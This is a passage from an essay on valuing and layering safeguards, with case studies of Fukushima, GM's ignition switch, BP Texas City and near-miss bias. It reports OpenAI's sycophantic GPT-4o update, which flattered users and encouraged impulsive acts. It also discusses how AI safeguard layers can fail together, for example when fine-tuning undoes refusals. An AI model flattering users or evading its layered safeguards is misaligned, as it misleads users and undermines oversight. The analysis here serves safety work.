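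Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, said the agency would still consider lives saved when setting pollution limits. But according to Health Policy Watch, its turbine rule contains no analysis of health benefits, priced or otherwise.

### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

Organisations can also overlook an unmeasured harm when a decision involves no prices. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

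OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The usual automated tests had gone well, and most of the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concerns. According to a summary of a report by Franzen, OpenAI overrode those concerns because of the positive feedback from ordinary users.

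The measured signals were incomplete and also misleading. People tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them, so sycophancy probably raised the user ratings, and so OpenAI was counting part of the harm as a benefit. Collecting more such ratings would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

The testers' doubts proved justified in this case, but they may also have had vague doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. A company that stopped for every such doubt would release very little. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, and would give more weight to expert opinion. This lets it act on a serious doubt without first quantifying it.

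### When the average has no limit

In the cases so far, someone could at least have guessed at the missing number, but the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers the expected loss may have no finite value.

Suppose that the chance of losing more than $1bn in a year is 1 in 100, the chance of losing more than $10bn is 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing more than $100bn is 1 in 10,000, and so on. Losses between $1bn and $10bn then add about $23m to the expected loss. Losses between $10bn and $100bn add another $23m, because they are ten times as large and a tenth as likely. An analyst who ignores losses above $10bn will get an expected loss of $23m, and one who stops at $1tn will get $69m. With no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite.

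Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are likely enough to dominate the average. Railway accidents are a milder example, since a few disasters dominated the record that Riddington and colleagues used.

Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that heavy tails can arise simply because people don't know how widely outcomes vary, a result he called the dismal theorem.

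1. An extra dollar is worth more to people who are poorer. Economists often assume that its value is *C*^(−η), where *C* is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures how much people dislike risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%.
2. To decide how much to pay now to protect a dollar of future consumption, an economist averages this value over all possible futures.
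3. If the logarithm of *C* follows a bell curve and its spread is known, the average is finite. As outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of a dollar rises.
4. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from a limited record, and the true spread may be larger. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into what statisticians call Student's *t* distribution, which has heavier tails. On a bell curve, the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the spread is estimated from ten observations, it is about 1 in 3,700.
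5. In those heavier tails, the probability falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises, so the average is infinite.

More observations make extreme outcomes less likely, but the average remains infinite however many are made. Weitzman therefore set a lower limit on consumption, which he related to the value people put on survival. This makes the average finite, but it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero, so the answer can depend mostly on where the limit is set. He concluded that this kind of uncertainty could matter more for climate policy than the choice of discount rate.

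The theorem assumes heavy tails and a value for the last dollar that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about which distribution to use, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many kinds of uncertainty. If the worst outcomes become rare quickly enough, or if the value of a dollar stops rising at some point, ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works.

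Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, challenged the second assumption in a 2011 symposium with Nordhaus and Weitzman. He argued that a value with no upper limit makes little sense, because it implies that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce a small risk of ruin. If the value is capped, the average is finite even with heavy tails. Pindyck also showed that thin tails can sometimes justify more spending than heavy ones, depending on the cap and on how much damage the less extreme outcomes do.

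Pindyck's objection is convincing. People accept small risks of death every day for modest benefits, which they would not do if they put an infinite value on survival. Jones's estimate for AI avoids the problem because it treats even human extinction as a finite loss. An infinite expected loss would also be useless for comparing safeguards, because a measure that removed half the danger and one that removed a billionth of it would both have an infinite benefit.

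Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its particular form. Those ideas still hold despite the objections, because a cap on losses makes the expected loss finite but not reliable. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the cap from $10bn to $1tn triples the expected loss. A safeguard that removed the whole risk for $40m a year would fail the cost-benefit test with the lower cap and pass with the higher one, and no accident record is long enough to determine which cap is right.

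## Failures that happen together

Ranking safeguards by cost per unit of risk reduction treats each one as if the organisation had no others. Most organisations have many, and some protect against the same accidents or fail for the same reasons. An analyst who ignores this will overrate a safeguard that duplicates existing protection and underrate one that works differently.

### Overlapping safeguards

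Suppose a chemical plant expects 50 fires and 50 leaks over the next ten years, and can afford two of three safeguards that cost the same. Smoke alarms would prevent 45 of the fires. Heat alarms would prevent 42 of those same 45. Valve inspections would prevent 30 of the leaks.

| Pair of safeguards | Separate benefits added up | Incidents actually prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarms and heat alarms | 87 | 45 |
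| Smoke alarms and valve inspections | 75 | 75 |
| Heat alarms and valve inspections | 72 | 72 |

The two kinds of alarm have the highest scores, so a plant that follows the ranking buys both and prevents 45 incidents, when the same money could have prevented 75.

All three scores are already correct, so better estimates wouldn't help. Suppose the second safeguard were not the heat alarms but a set of gas detectors that prevented 42 leaks. The scores would still be 45, 42 and 30, but buying the detectors with the smoke alarms would prevent 87 incidents and be the best choice. An organisation that looks only at the scores would buy the same pair in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

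*What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that ranking safeguards also fails when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, meaning that they tend to do well or badly together. Suppose two security measures would each prevent 60 attacks if the attackers behave as the police expect and none if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. Each measure prevents 30 attacks on average, while a third would prevent 28 whatever the attackers do. Ranking selects the first two, which together prevent either 120 attacks or none, an average of 60. Combining one of them with the third prevents either 88 or 28, an average of 58.

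Someone who cares only about the average should still take the top two. But most people would give up two prevented attacks to avoid an even chance of having no protection, and a list of separate scores doesn't show them this choice. Cox finds the same fault in scoring systems for terrorism, pollution, computer security and business risk, and recommends comparing whole portfolios of safeguards instead.

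### Scoring whole portfolios

Defenders of ranking can reply that it needs only a small change. The plant could buy the best safeguard, rescore the others by what each would add, and repeat until the money runs out. Once it had smoke alarms, the heat alarms' score would fall to zero and valve inspections would come next.

This works well for simple overlaps. It can fail when safeguards depend on each other, such as an alarm and the only night guard who could hear it. Each might add nothing without the other, so a plant buying one at a time would buy neither, even if the pair was the best purchase available. To be sure of finding the best portfolio, the plant has to compare combinations. Twenty safeguards make 190 pairs and more than a million possible portfolios.

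A computer can search a million portfolios quickly, but finding out what each combination of safeguards would do takes far more work, since the record of one alarm doesn't show which fires another would have caught. Portfolios are also harder to explain to a board than a numbered list, because adding one safeguard can mean dropping another. A reasonable compromise is to group safeguards by the accidents they prevent and by whatever could disable them, then look for overlaps among those that have a real chance of being funded.

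Rescoring can undervalue a backup. The heat alarms add nothing in this example only because the smoke alarms are assumed to work in all 45 fires. A manager who says "we already have alarms" makes the same assumption. If the smoke alarms sometimes fail, the heat alarms are a useful backup, provided the two don't fail together.

### Layers with a shared weakness

Suppose a plant has two layers of protection, each of which misses 1 dangerous event in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both layers will miss the same event only once in 10,000. But both may have the same design fault, or the same technician may have serviced them badly. When one cause disables several safeguards at once, engineers call it common-cause failure.

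The nuclear, railway and chemical industries commonly estimate it with the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a fixed fraction of each layer's misses, called β, comes from shared causes that defeat both layers. If each layer misses a fraction *p* of dangerous events:

*chance that both miss = βp + [(1 − β)p]²*

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers unrelated misses that coincide. With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. Both layers therefore miss about 1 event in 925, and shared causes account for more than 90% of these misses.

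The last column of this table assumes that the plant faces one dangerous event a year and loses $1bn if both layers miss it.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both layers miss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | $198,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | $1.08m |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | $5.03m |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | $10m |

Suppose the plant could add a third layer of a different kind, which would catch 99% of what the first two miss and cost $500,000 a year. An analyst who assumes the existing layers are independent will value it at $99,000 a year and reject it. If β is actually 10%, the third layer is worth $1.07m a year, nearly eleven times as much, and the plant should buy it. The error grows as the existing layers become more reliable. If each missed only 1 event in 1,000 and β was still 10%, the analyst would underestimate the remaining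 risk by a factor of about 100.

A third copy of the existing layers would be a much worse purchase, saving only about $80,000 a year, because the shared causes would make it fail too. The plant's expected loss would never fall below $1m, however many copies it bought.

A weaker safeguard can be a better second layer than a stronger one if it fails for different reasons. Two similar layers that each miss 1 event in 100 will together miss 1 in 925 if β, the share of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%. Replacing one of them with an unrelated layer that misses 1 in 10 would reduce this to 1 in 1,000, even though the replacement looks ten times worse when each layer is scored separately.

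The model's weak point is its value for β. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, engineers answer a checklist about how separate the layers are in design and operation, then convert the score into a value for β. The checklist relies on generic assumptions. Because the expected loss rises almost in proportion to β, an estimate that is half the true value understates the loss by nearly half.

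Measuring joint failures directly takes far more testing than measuring the failures of one layer. By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a miss show that one layer misses no more than 1 event in 100. Showing that two layers together miss no more than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results is much cheaper, but it is correct only if β is zero.

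### Fukushima

The beta-factor model is meant mainly for breakdowns whose causes analysts don't model individually. Risk models for nuclear plants usually treat a flood or a large fire as a separate event, because it can disable equipment that would otherwise have nothing in common. If an analyst leaves the flood out, a value of β based on ordinary breakdowns won't account for it.

Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had this weakness. Its first four reactors stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. According to a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, all of their alternating-current equipment and most of their direct-current equipment was on the ground floor or in the basement. The doors and air intakes had no protection against flooding, so water even a metre above the ground could have cut off all power to all four reactors.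 An earthquake strong enough to cause a tsunami may also cut the plant off from the grid, leaving it dependent on its backup generators.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down (Taipei Times, 2025). Another generator in the same basement would have increased the calculated reliability of the backup power, but it would have flooded with the others.

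TEPCO had received a warning three years before the 2011 tsunami. It originally designed the Fukushima plant for a sea level of 3.1 metres and later raised this to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a magnitude-8 earthquake of a type that causes large tsunamis could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the part off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. The body estimated the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch. In 2008 TEPCO had a model of an 1896 earthquake further north rerun as if the earthquake had struck off Fukushima, and the calculated wave reached 15.7 metres.

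In June 2008 TEPCO's engineers presented this figure to the deputy head of its nuclear division, and it surprised everyone who had not already seen it. Keeping out such a wave would take a wall about 10 metres high on ground already 10 metres above sea level, or a lower wall with an offshore breakwater. That summer the deputy head suspended work on the defences and decided that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers should first examine the assumptions behind the figure, which would take about three years.

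There were real grounds for doubt. The research body had graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. In 2004, a panel of earthquake specialists gave 60% of their confidence, on average, to the theory that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench, and the rest to competing theories. TEPCO's spokesman later described the calculation, in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, as a trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models".

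The difficulty of building defences also influenced whether TEPCO accepted the estimate. In a paper for other power companies, TEPCO's staff listed the problems with accepting the research body's view. One was that doing so would immediately put the expected wave far above the plant's existing defences, and TEPCO couldn't build what it needed in a short time. That was a reason to find something quicker to build, but it had no bearing on how high the wave might be. Somebody at Japan Atomic Power, another nuclear company, asked in an internal meeting whether it was acceptable to put the matter off like this, but the company went along with TEPCO's plan.

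The probability of a large wave was as uncertain as its height. In 2004 TEPCO's consultants put the yearly chance of a wave above 10 metres at one of the reactors at just under 1 in 100,000. A second study, delivered after the accident in the same month, put it at just under 1 in 10,000. A court later assessed TEPCO's own losses at ¥13.3tn. If every such wave did that much damage, the expected loss over 30 years would be about ¥4bn on the first estimate and ¥40bn on the second. A ¥20bn defence would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only on the second estimate. Neither figure was used in a full calculation of the plant's risk, because methods for including tsunamis in one were not yet ready for practical use. Operators instead chose a wave height to design for, and TEPCO had no defences against waves that rose above the plant's 10-metre-high ground.

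TEPCO could have protected the backup power while it questioned the estimate. Slides for a February 2008 meeting, when it expected a wave of at least 7.7 metres, had already listed spare motors for the seawater pumps and better seals for doors and pipe openings. Japan Atomic Power took some cheaper measures at its Tokai plant. By September 2009 it had built an embankment from soil left over from other work and fitted flood doors and shutters. These gave some protection against floods from any source, although the court found that they did not make the buildings properly watertight and that the company had not acted out of fear of an imminent wave.

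Arab News mentions another option, putting backup power on high ground. This resembles the unrelated third layer because it doesn't depend on where the earthquake starts or on a wall being high enough. It might not have prevented the meltdowns, though, because the wave also destroyed the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling.

### The rulings on TEPCO's executives

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3tn, believed to be the largest damages award ever made in Japan, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a separate case, the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) ruled that the state did not have to compensate victims for failing to regulate the plant more strictly. However, it considered the tsunami calculation reasonable, according to the nuclear industry association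 JAIF.

The Tokyo High Court overturned the award against the executives in June 2025. In the judgment on the Courts of Japan website, it reasoned that if a wave that high could come at any time, TEPCO could not have kept the reactors running while it built a wall. The company would have had to shut down both this plant and its neighbour, which together supplied about 23% of the electricity used in its area. Nuclear fuel cost at most ¥0.6 per kilowatt-hour, and fuel for the replacement power stations cost at least ¥6.9. The executives therefore needed evidence strong enough to justify the shutdown to everyone it would affect, and the court did not think the disputed assessment met that standard.

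This test is defensible for deciding whether individuals should pay trillions of yen, but it is a poor way to choose safeguards, because it considers only whether the evidence justifies the most expensive response. Sealing a basement can be worthwhile even when the probability of a flood is far too low to justify closing two power stations. The shareholders argued that sealing the buildings would have taken about two years and prevented the accident. The court answered that before 2011 engineers tried first to keep water off the site, and used seals only as a supplement. It didn't think anyone would have relied on seals alone against a wave several metres above the ground. That is probably true, but it also shows how much the plant depended on a single layer of protection.

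Hiroyuki Kawai, the shareholders' lead lawyer, objected that nobody has ever accurately predicted a major earthquake (TerraDaily). If executives need to act only when a disaster seems imminent, they may never have to prepare for earthquakes. The court partly anticipated this objection, writing that directors of nuclear companies should face a stricter standard after Fukushima. One of the shareholders said she would take the case to the Supreme Court.

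### Layers of AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models, describes several. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, and they restrict who can use the model and for what.

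Some of these layers can fail for the same reason. A classifier may itself be a language model, and if a developer builds it from the model it is supposed to check, or trains both on the same examples, both may miss a type of harm that those examples don't include. Further training can also undo two safeguards at once, by weakening a model's refusals and bringing back knowledge that the developer had removed. Checking a user's identity doesn't depend on how a model interprets a request, so it may add more protection than a second excellent classifier, even if it stops few people by itself.

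The Frontier Model Forum points out that layers give developers flexibility, since a better-behaved model might need fewer restrictions on access. Relaxing those restrictions can be sensible, but they may be the layer that shares the fewest weaknesses with the others. A developer who assumes that all its layers are independent will underestimate how much protection it loses by removing the restrictions, just as the analyst undervalued the third layer at the plant.

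Calculating the size of this error requires a value for β, but engineers have little operating data on shared failures even in ordinary software. One program can also share different weaknesses with different layers. For example, a classifier might share training data with the main model and servers with the system that checks users' identities. People trying to misuse a model also look for requests that get past every layer, so a β measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low for deliberate misuse.

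According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which layer is weak, while combined tests can reveal failures among parts that work properly in isolation. Some developers and outside researchers have started to use the results to estimate the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. This portfolio approach could be expensive. Confirming that two layers together miss only 1 harmful request in 10,000 would take about 30,000 realistic tests, and a new version of the model could make the results out of date.

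### One model with many users

Copies of one AI model can also fail together, even if each user's safeguards are sound. Suppose that 10,000 companies use the same model to process payments, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a failure that costs it $1m. If the failures are unrelated, there will be about ten a year and rarely more than 20. If they all come from one shared fault, there will be none in most years, but about once in a thousand years all 10,000 failures will happen at once.

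The expected loss is $10m a year in both cases, so they look equally bad in a calculation based on averages. An insurer with $50m in reserve could pay the claims from unrelated failures, but a shared failure would cost $10bn and bankrupt it. The true cost would probably be higher, because 10,000 companies would be seeking a replacement at the same time.

No single company has much reason to prevent shared failures. Keeping a different model ready as a backup would save each company at most $1,000 a year on average, whether or not the failures are related. The extra harm from a shared failure falls mostly on other companies and the public, so each company leaves it out of its calculation.

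A shared model also has the advantage that its developer can repair every copy it controls at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Correcting the same fault in thousands of separately built chatbots would have taken much longer. This favours a shared model when faults are easy to notice and do little harm before the repair, but a second, different model is more useful when a fault could stay hidden or do permanent damage within hours.

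## How a safeguard is put off inside an organisation

Even a safeguard that is clearly worth its price needs someone to propose it, someone to pay for it and several other people to agree. Any of them can delay it, often for reasons that make sense in their own job.

### How a proposal stalls

In many companies, an engineer who wants to change a product has to make a business case, an argument that the change will earn or save more than it costs. This is easy enough for a feature that customers will pay for, but the return on a safeguard is accidents that don't happen, which never appear in the accounts.

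The engineer also has to prove the benefit, while nobody has to prove that leaving the product alone is safe. For a rare accident, this burden of proof can decide the outcome, because neither side has the data. If the chance of a $10bn loss might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, neither the engineer nor a sceptic can show whether safeguard B is worth $4m, so the sceptic prevails.

An organisation may also put off a safeguard when one department pays for it and others get the savings. Suppose a $200,000 valve would save a company $1m in expected damage and compensation. The maintenance department pays for the valve, but the savings go to the departments that handle insurance and lawsuits. A maintenance manager whose bonus depends on keeping to a budget sees only a $200,000 overspend.

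Large organisations also send proposals through several committees, any of which can reject them. If each of four committees approves a worthwhile safeguard 80% of the time, only 41% of such safeguards get through. Companies have these committees because they also stop bad ideas.

An organisation can usually put off a safeguard without anyone rejecting it. A manager who rejected it would have to give a reason, and might have to defend that reason in court after an accident. Asking for more data, or moving the item to next year's budget, leaves the manager with little to defend.

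### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted several small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could turn it out of the "run" position. The engine would then stop, the driver would lose power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags would not open in a crash. The engineer in charge of the switch, Ray DeGiorgio, had approved it in 2002 knowing that it fell well below GM's specification.

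Complaints began almost as soon as the Cobalt went on sale in 2004, and that November GM opened a problem report on keys that turned when a driver's knee touched them. GM warned dealers in February 2005 that the engine could stall, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM later hired to investigate. GM told them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but did not write to the customers itself. On 1 March engineers showed a review committee two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the ignition switch.

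GM then closed the file. Its reasons, read out at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, were that the "tooling cost and piece prices are too high" and that "none of the solutions represent an acceptable business case". In May 2005 another engineer, Doug Parks, asked for a plug to fit in the head of the key, calling it the only quick solution. GM opened a new report and planned a redesigned key and, in the longer term, a stronger switch.

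| Proposed fix | Cost | What GM did |
|---|---|---|
| Plug that turns the slot in the key into a hole, so the key ring can't swing as far | Not stated | Offered it months later, to customers who complained |
| New key made with a hole | Less than $1 a car | Fitted it in 2009, after a dispute with the supplier |
| Stronger switch | 90 cents a car, plus about $400,000 for tooling | Dropped it in 2005, then made the change in 2006 without telling most of its engineers |

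*Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) gives the price of the stronger switch. That price includes an unrelated electrical improvement, so the safety part cost even less. Fitting the switch to all of the roughly 2.6m cars that GM eventually recalled would have cost about $2.7m. At $5m per statistical life, half of today's $10m value, the switch would have been worth buying if GM expected it to prevent one death for every 4.7m cars.

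GM's engineers didn't weigh deaths against the cost of a fix because they didn't think the fault was a safety problem. They reasoned that a driver whose engine stalled could still steer to the side of the road, so they classed the fault as an inconvenience. In a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Valukas testified under oath that GM judged the fixes on price because it treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience. Ford's memo had at least put a value on the people who would burn, but GM left deaths out of the comparison, so even 90 cents seemed a lot to spend on a fix.

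The engineers' mistake may have been honest, since Valukas found that they did not understand how the switch affected the airbags. But some people at GM clearly saw that stalling was dangerous. In 2004 the company had recalled about 15,000 other vehicles because they might stall. In October 2005 an employee whose Chevrolet Impala cut out at 45 miles per hour wrote that it was "a serious safety problem" and predicted a big recall, which came nearly nine years later. GM also kept the word "stalling" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers because it thought customers might associate it with danger, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that stalling was harmless. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, criticised Valukas for accepting the engineers' explanation.

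Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told staff that the investigators had found no evidence of any employee trading safety against cost, according to Automotive World. Valukas was more careful about the company as a whole. *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) quotes him as writing that he could not conclude that "the atmosphere of cost-cutting had no impact" on the delay. Both statements could be true, because an engineer who has already classed a fault as a nuisance can refuse to spend money on it without ever weighing the cost against safety.

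The 2006 change to the switch made matters worse for people who already owned the cars. DeGiorgio authorised the stronger part under the old part number, so GM's investigators could not see why newer Cobalts behaved differently. In 2007 federal safety officials asked GM about crashes in which airbags had not opened. GM assigned an investigator to chart them, and for the next two years he gathered information and little else happened. Barra called a common response to proposals at GM the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan without intending to carry it out.

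MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's outside lawyers were warning of expensive verdicts by 2011. By the spring of 2012 some staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags, but GM took another 20 months or so to tell the regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, prosecutors blamed staff who delayed the recall until GM "could fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. The staff could have recalled the cars they already knew about and gone on investigating the rest.

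At first GM linked 13 deaths to the switch, counting only crashes in which an airbag had failed to open. By September 2015 it acknowledged 15. Automotive Fleet put the number at 124. Much of the gap probably comes from crashes that followed a stall. GM's first count left these out, but Barra wanted the company's compensation programme to cover them.

In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900m to the government, more than 300 times the price of the stronger switches, and it paid victims hundreds of millions more. Unlike Meta's calculation about scam advertisements, GM's decision was therefore bad even for its shareholders. Nobody had compared the cost of the fix with what GM itself could lose, let alone with the loss to everyone else.

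### The BP refinery at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). The fuel came from a blowdown drum, a vessel that takes in liquid and vapour from a processing unit when the pressure gets too high. This one, installed in the 1950s, vented straight into the open air. The usual alternative is a flare, which burns the vapour before it can drift and collect. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

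BP had a good opportunity to replace the drum in 2002, when an environmental project at the refinery led to plans to remove it. "To economize", the refinery decided against fitting a flare in its place, the board's lead investigator, Don Holmstrom, said in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. He added that the refinery had skipped safety reviews that federal rules required. Like GM, BP knew the price of the safeguard but had not done the work that would have shown its benefit.

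BP took over the Texas City refinery in 1999 when it merged with Amoco, and soon afterwards its chief executive, John Browne, told all BP refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%. Much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. In late 2004 refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut another 25% in 2005. The cuts reduced the number of operators, the training budget and the upkeep of equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and BP had "left the Texas City refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe".

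A flat percentage cut takes the same share from every budget, regardless of how much risk the spending reduces, which is almost the opposite of ranking safeguards by cost per unit of risk reduction. It also reverses the burden of proof, because managers could remove inspectors without showing that the refinery would be as safe without them, while an engineer who wanted a flare had to justify it.

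Facing South's *Blast at BP Texas refinery in '05 foreshadowed Gulf disaster* (2010) reports that, among other cuts, refinery managers shed dozens of inspectors and maintenance workers to save just over $1m, and cancelled the safety calendars to save $40,000. The former plant manager, Don Parus, later testified that 22 workers had died there in the 30 years before three more deaths in 2004. BP valued a life at $10m, so even without a major explosion, deaths at the refinery were costing about $7.3m a year. If the $1m was a yearly saving, a rise of about a seventh in the death rate would have cancelled it out.

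BP disputed the board's account. A spokesman, Neil Chapman, told EHS Today that the company's own investigation had not identified funding or budget decisions as root causes. His objection is reasonable for the general cuts, because it is hard to show that a particular budget cut caused a particular operator's mistake. It is much weaker for the drum, where the board identified a specific safeguard and found that the refinery had gone without it to save money.

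### The three little pigs

The best-known evidence against BP is a cost comparison called the "three little pigs" memo, after the children's story about houses of straw, sticks and bricks. Brent Coon, a lawyer for families of the dead workers, found it among BP's internal documents. People's World, citing the Houston Chronicle, reported that BP had priced each worker's life at $10m and concluded it would be cheaper to pay for a possible explosion than to make buildings blast-resistant.

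That account needs more caution than it usually gets because it is the interpretation of Coon, who was suing BP. The Daily Beast reports that he had been using the pigs himself to explain how he believed the company chose its trailers. A document that uses a children's story to explain cost-benefit analysis does not prove that anyone used the same calculation to decide where people would work at Texas City.

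BP deliberately put a monetary value on lives. In 1999 Robert Mancini, a member of its risk management team, wrote to other managers that Amoco had generally been unwilling to do so. He called this "more a cultural issue than a technical one" and said BP would have to address it.

The price put on a life was not low. American policymakers use about $10m today, after 25 years of inflation. At that value, the 15 deaths come to $150m. Suppose that stronger buildings would have cost an extra $1m, lasted 20 years and saved all 15 people. Their expected benefit would have been $1.5m if the yearly chance of such an explosion was 1 in 2,000, but only $300,000 if it was 1 in 10,000. Either way, comparing only weak and strong buildings would have left out the cheapest safeguard, parking the trailers somewhere else.

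### Why lucky escapes make waiting look safe

Most drivers whose Cobalts stalled got safely to the side of the road. Each stall was a warning, but it also seemed to show that stalling was harmless. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this reaction to near misses, events in which only luck prevented a failure.

In one experiment, students and people who worked for NASA read about the manager of a space mission and rated his or her performance. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers like this will promote those who skipped a safeguard and avoided failure by luck.

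In a second set of experiments, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on through dangerous weather or wait. Everyone saw the same data on how often rovers failed, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive because its members felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

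People should arguably feel somewhat safer after a near miss, because surviving a hazard is evidence about the risk, but a single near miss is usually very weak evidence. Suppose a refinery's engineers think the chance that a gas cloud ignites is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, which gives an average estimate of 5.5%. If a cloud forms and drifts away harmlessly, their estimate should fall only to 5.3%.

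The same escape also shows that clouds form. If the engineers had expected one cloud every 20 years and have now seen two in two years, they have far more reason to raise their estimate of the danger than to lower it. Feynman similarly argued that a safe shuttle landing did not cancel the evidence from the eroded seals that hot gas had reached places it should never have reached.

A game about a Martian rover puts nobody's life or career at risk, and engineers with years of experience of one machine may do better than its players. In later work, though, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found the same pattern in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions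 when they saw it as one that almost did. A safety team's report on a stalled car should therefore describe the lorry that swerved to avoid it as well as the driver who got home.

### Do safeguards cost less than people expect?

A proposal can also fail because its cost is overestimated. The best evidence comes from government rules, because regulators publish cost forecasts that researchers can check later. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

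When a rule's total cost was lower than forecast, the reason was often that the rule had achieved less than expected, which weakens the argument for discounting any quoted price. Suppose a regulator expects factories to spend $100m removing 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant, but half of them ignore the rule and the rest spend $50m removing 500 tonnes. The forecast total was twice the actual cost, but the forecast cost per tonne, $100,000, was correct. Anyone ranking the rule by cost per unit of risk reduction would therefore have had the right figure.

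In other cases each unit did cost less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues found that unforeseen new technology appeared to be an important reason, especially under rules that gave companies a financial incentive to comply. They thought regulators' estimating methods might also have contributed. This kind of error does affect a ranking, because it makes a safeguard look less worthwhile than it is.

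The sample also leaves out every rule that regulators abandoned because it looked too expensive. The costs of these rules are the most likely to have been overestimated, but nobody will find out what they would have been. The same problem arises inside a company, where a low estimate is checked when the work is done, but a high estimate can lead managers to cancel the project, so it is never checked.

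A railway or car maker should still hesitate to assume that its quotes are too high. TPWS, Britain's cheaper device for stopping trains at red signals, more than tripled in price between the decision to fit it and the final bill. Regulators also rarely compare a rule's actual costs and benefits with the original forecast. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) could draw on peer-reviewed studies of actual costs for just 13 significant Environmental Protection Agency rules.

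### When waiting pays

If prices do fall, putting off a safeguard can be the right decision. Suppose one costs $10m today and will cost $5m next year. Waiting saves $5m but leaves the organisation exposed for a year:

*gain from waiting = fall in price − expected loss that the safeguard would have prevented meanwhile*

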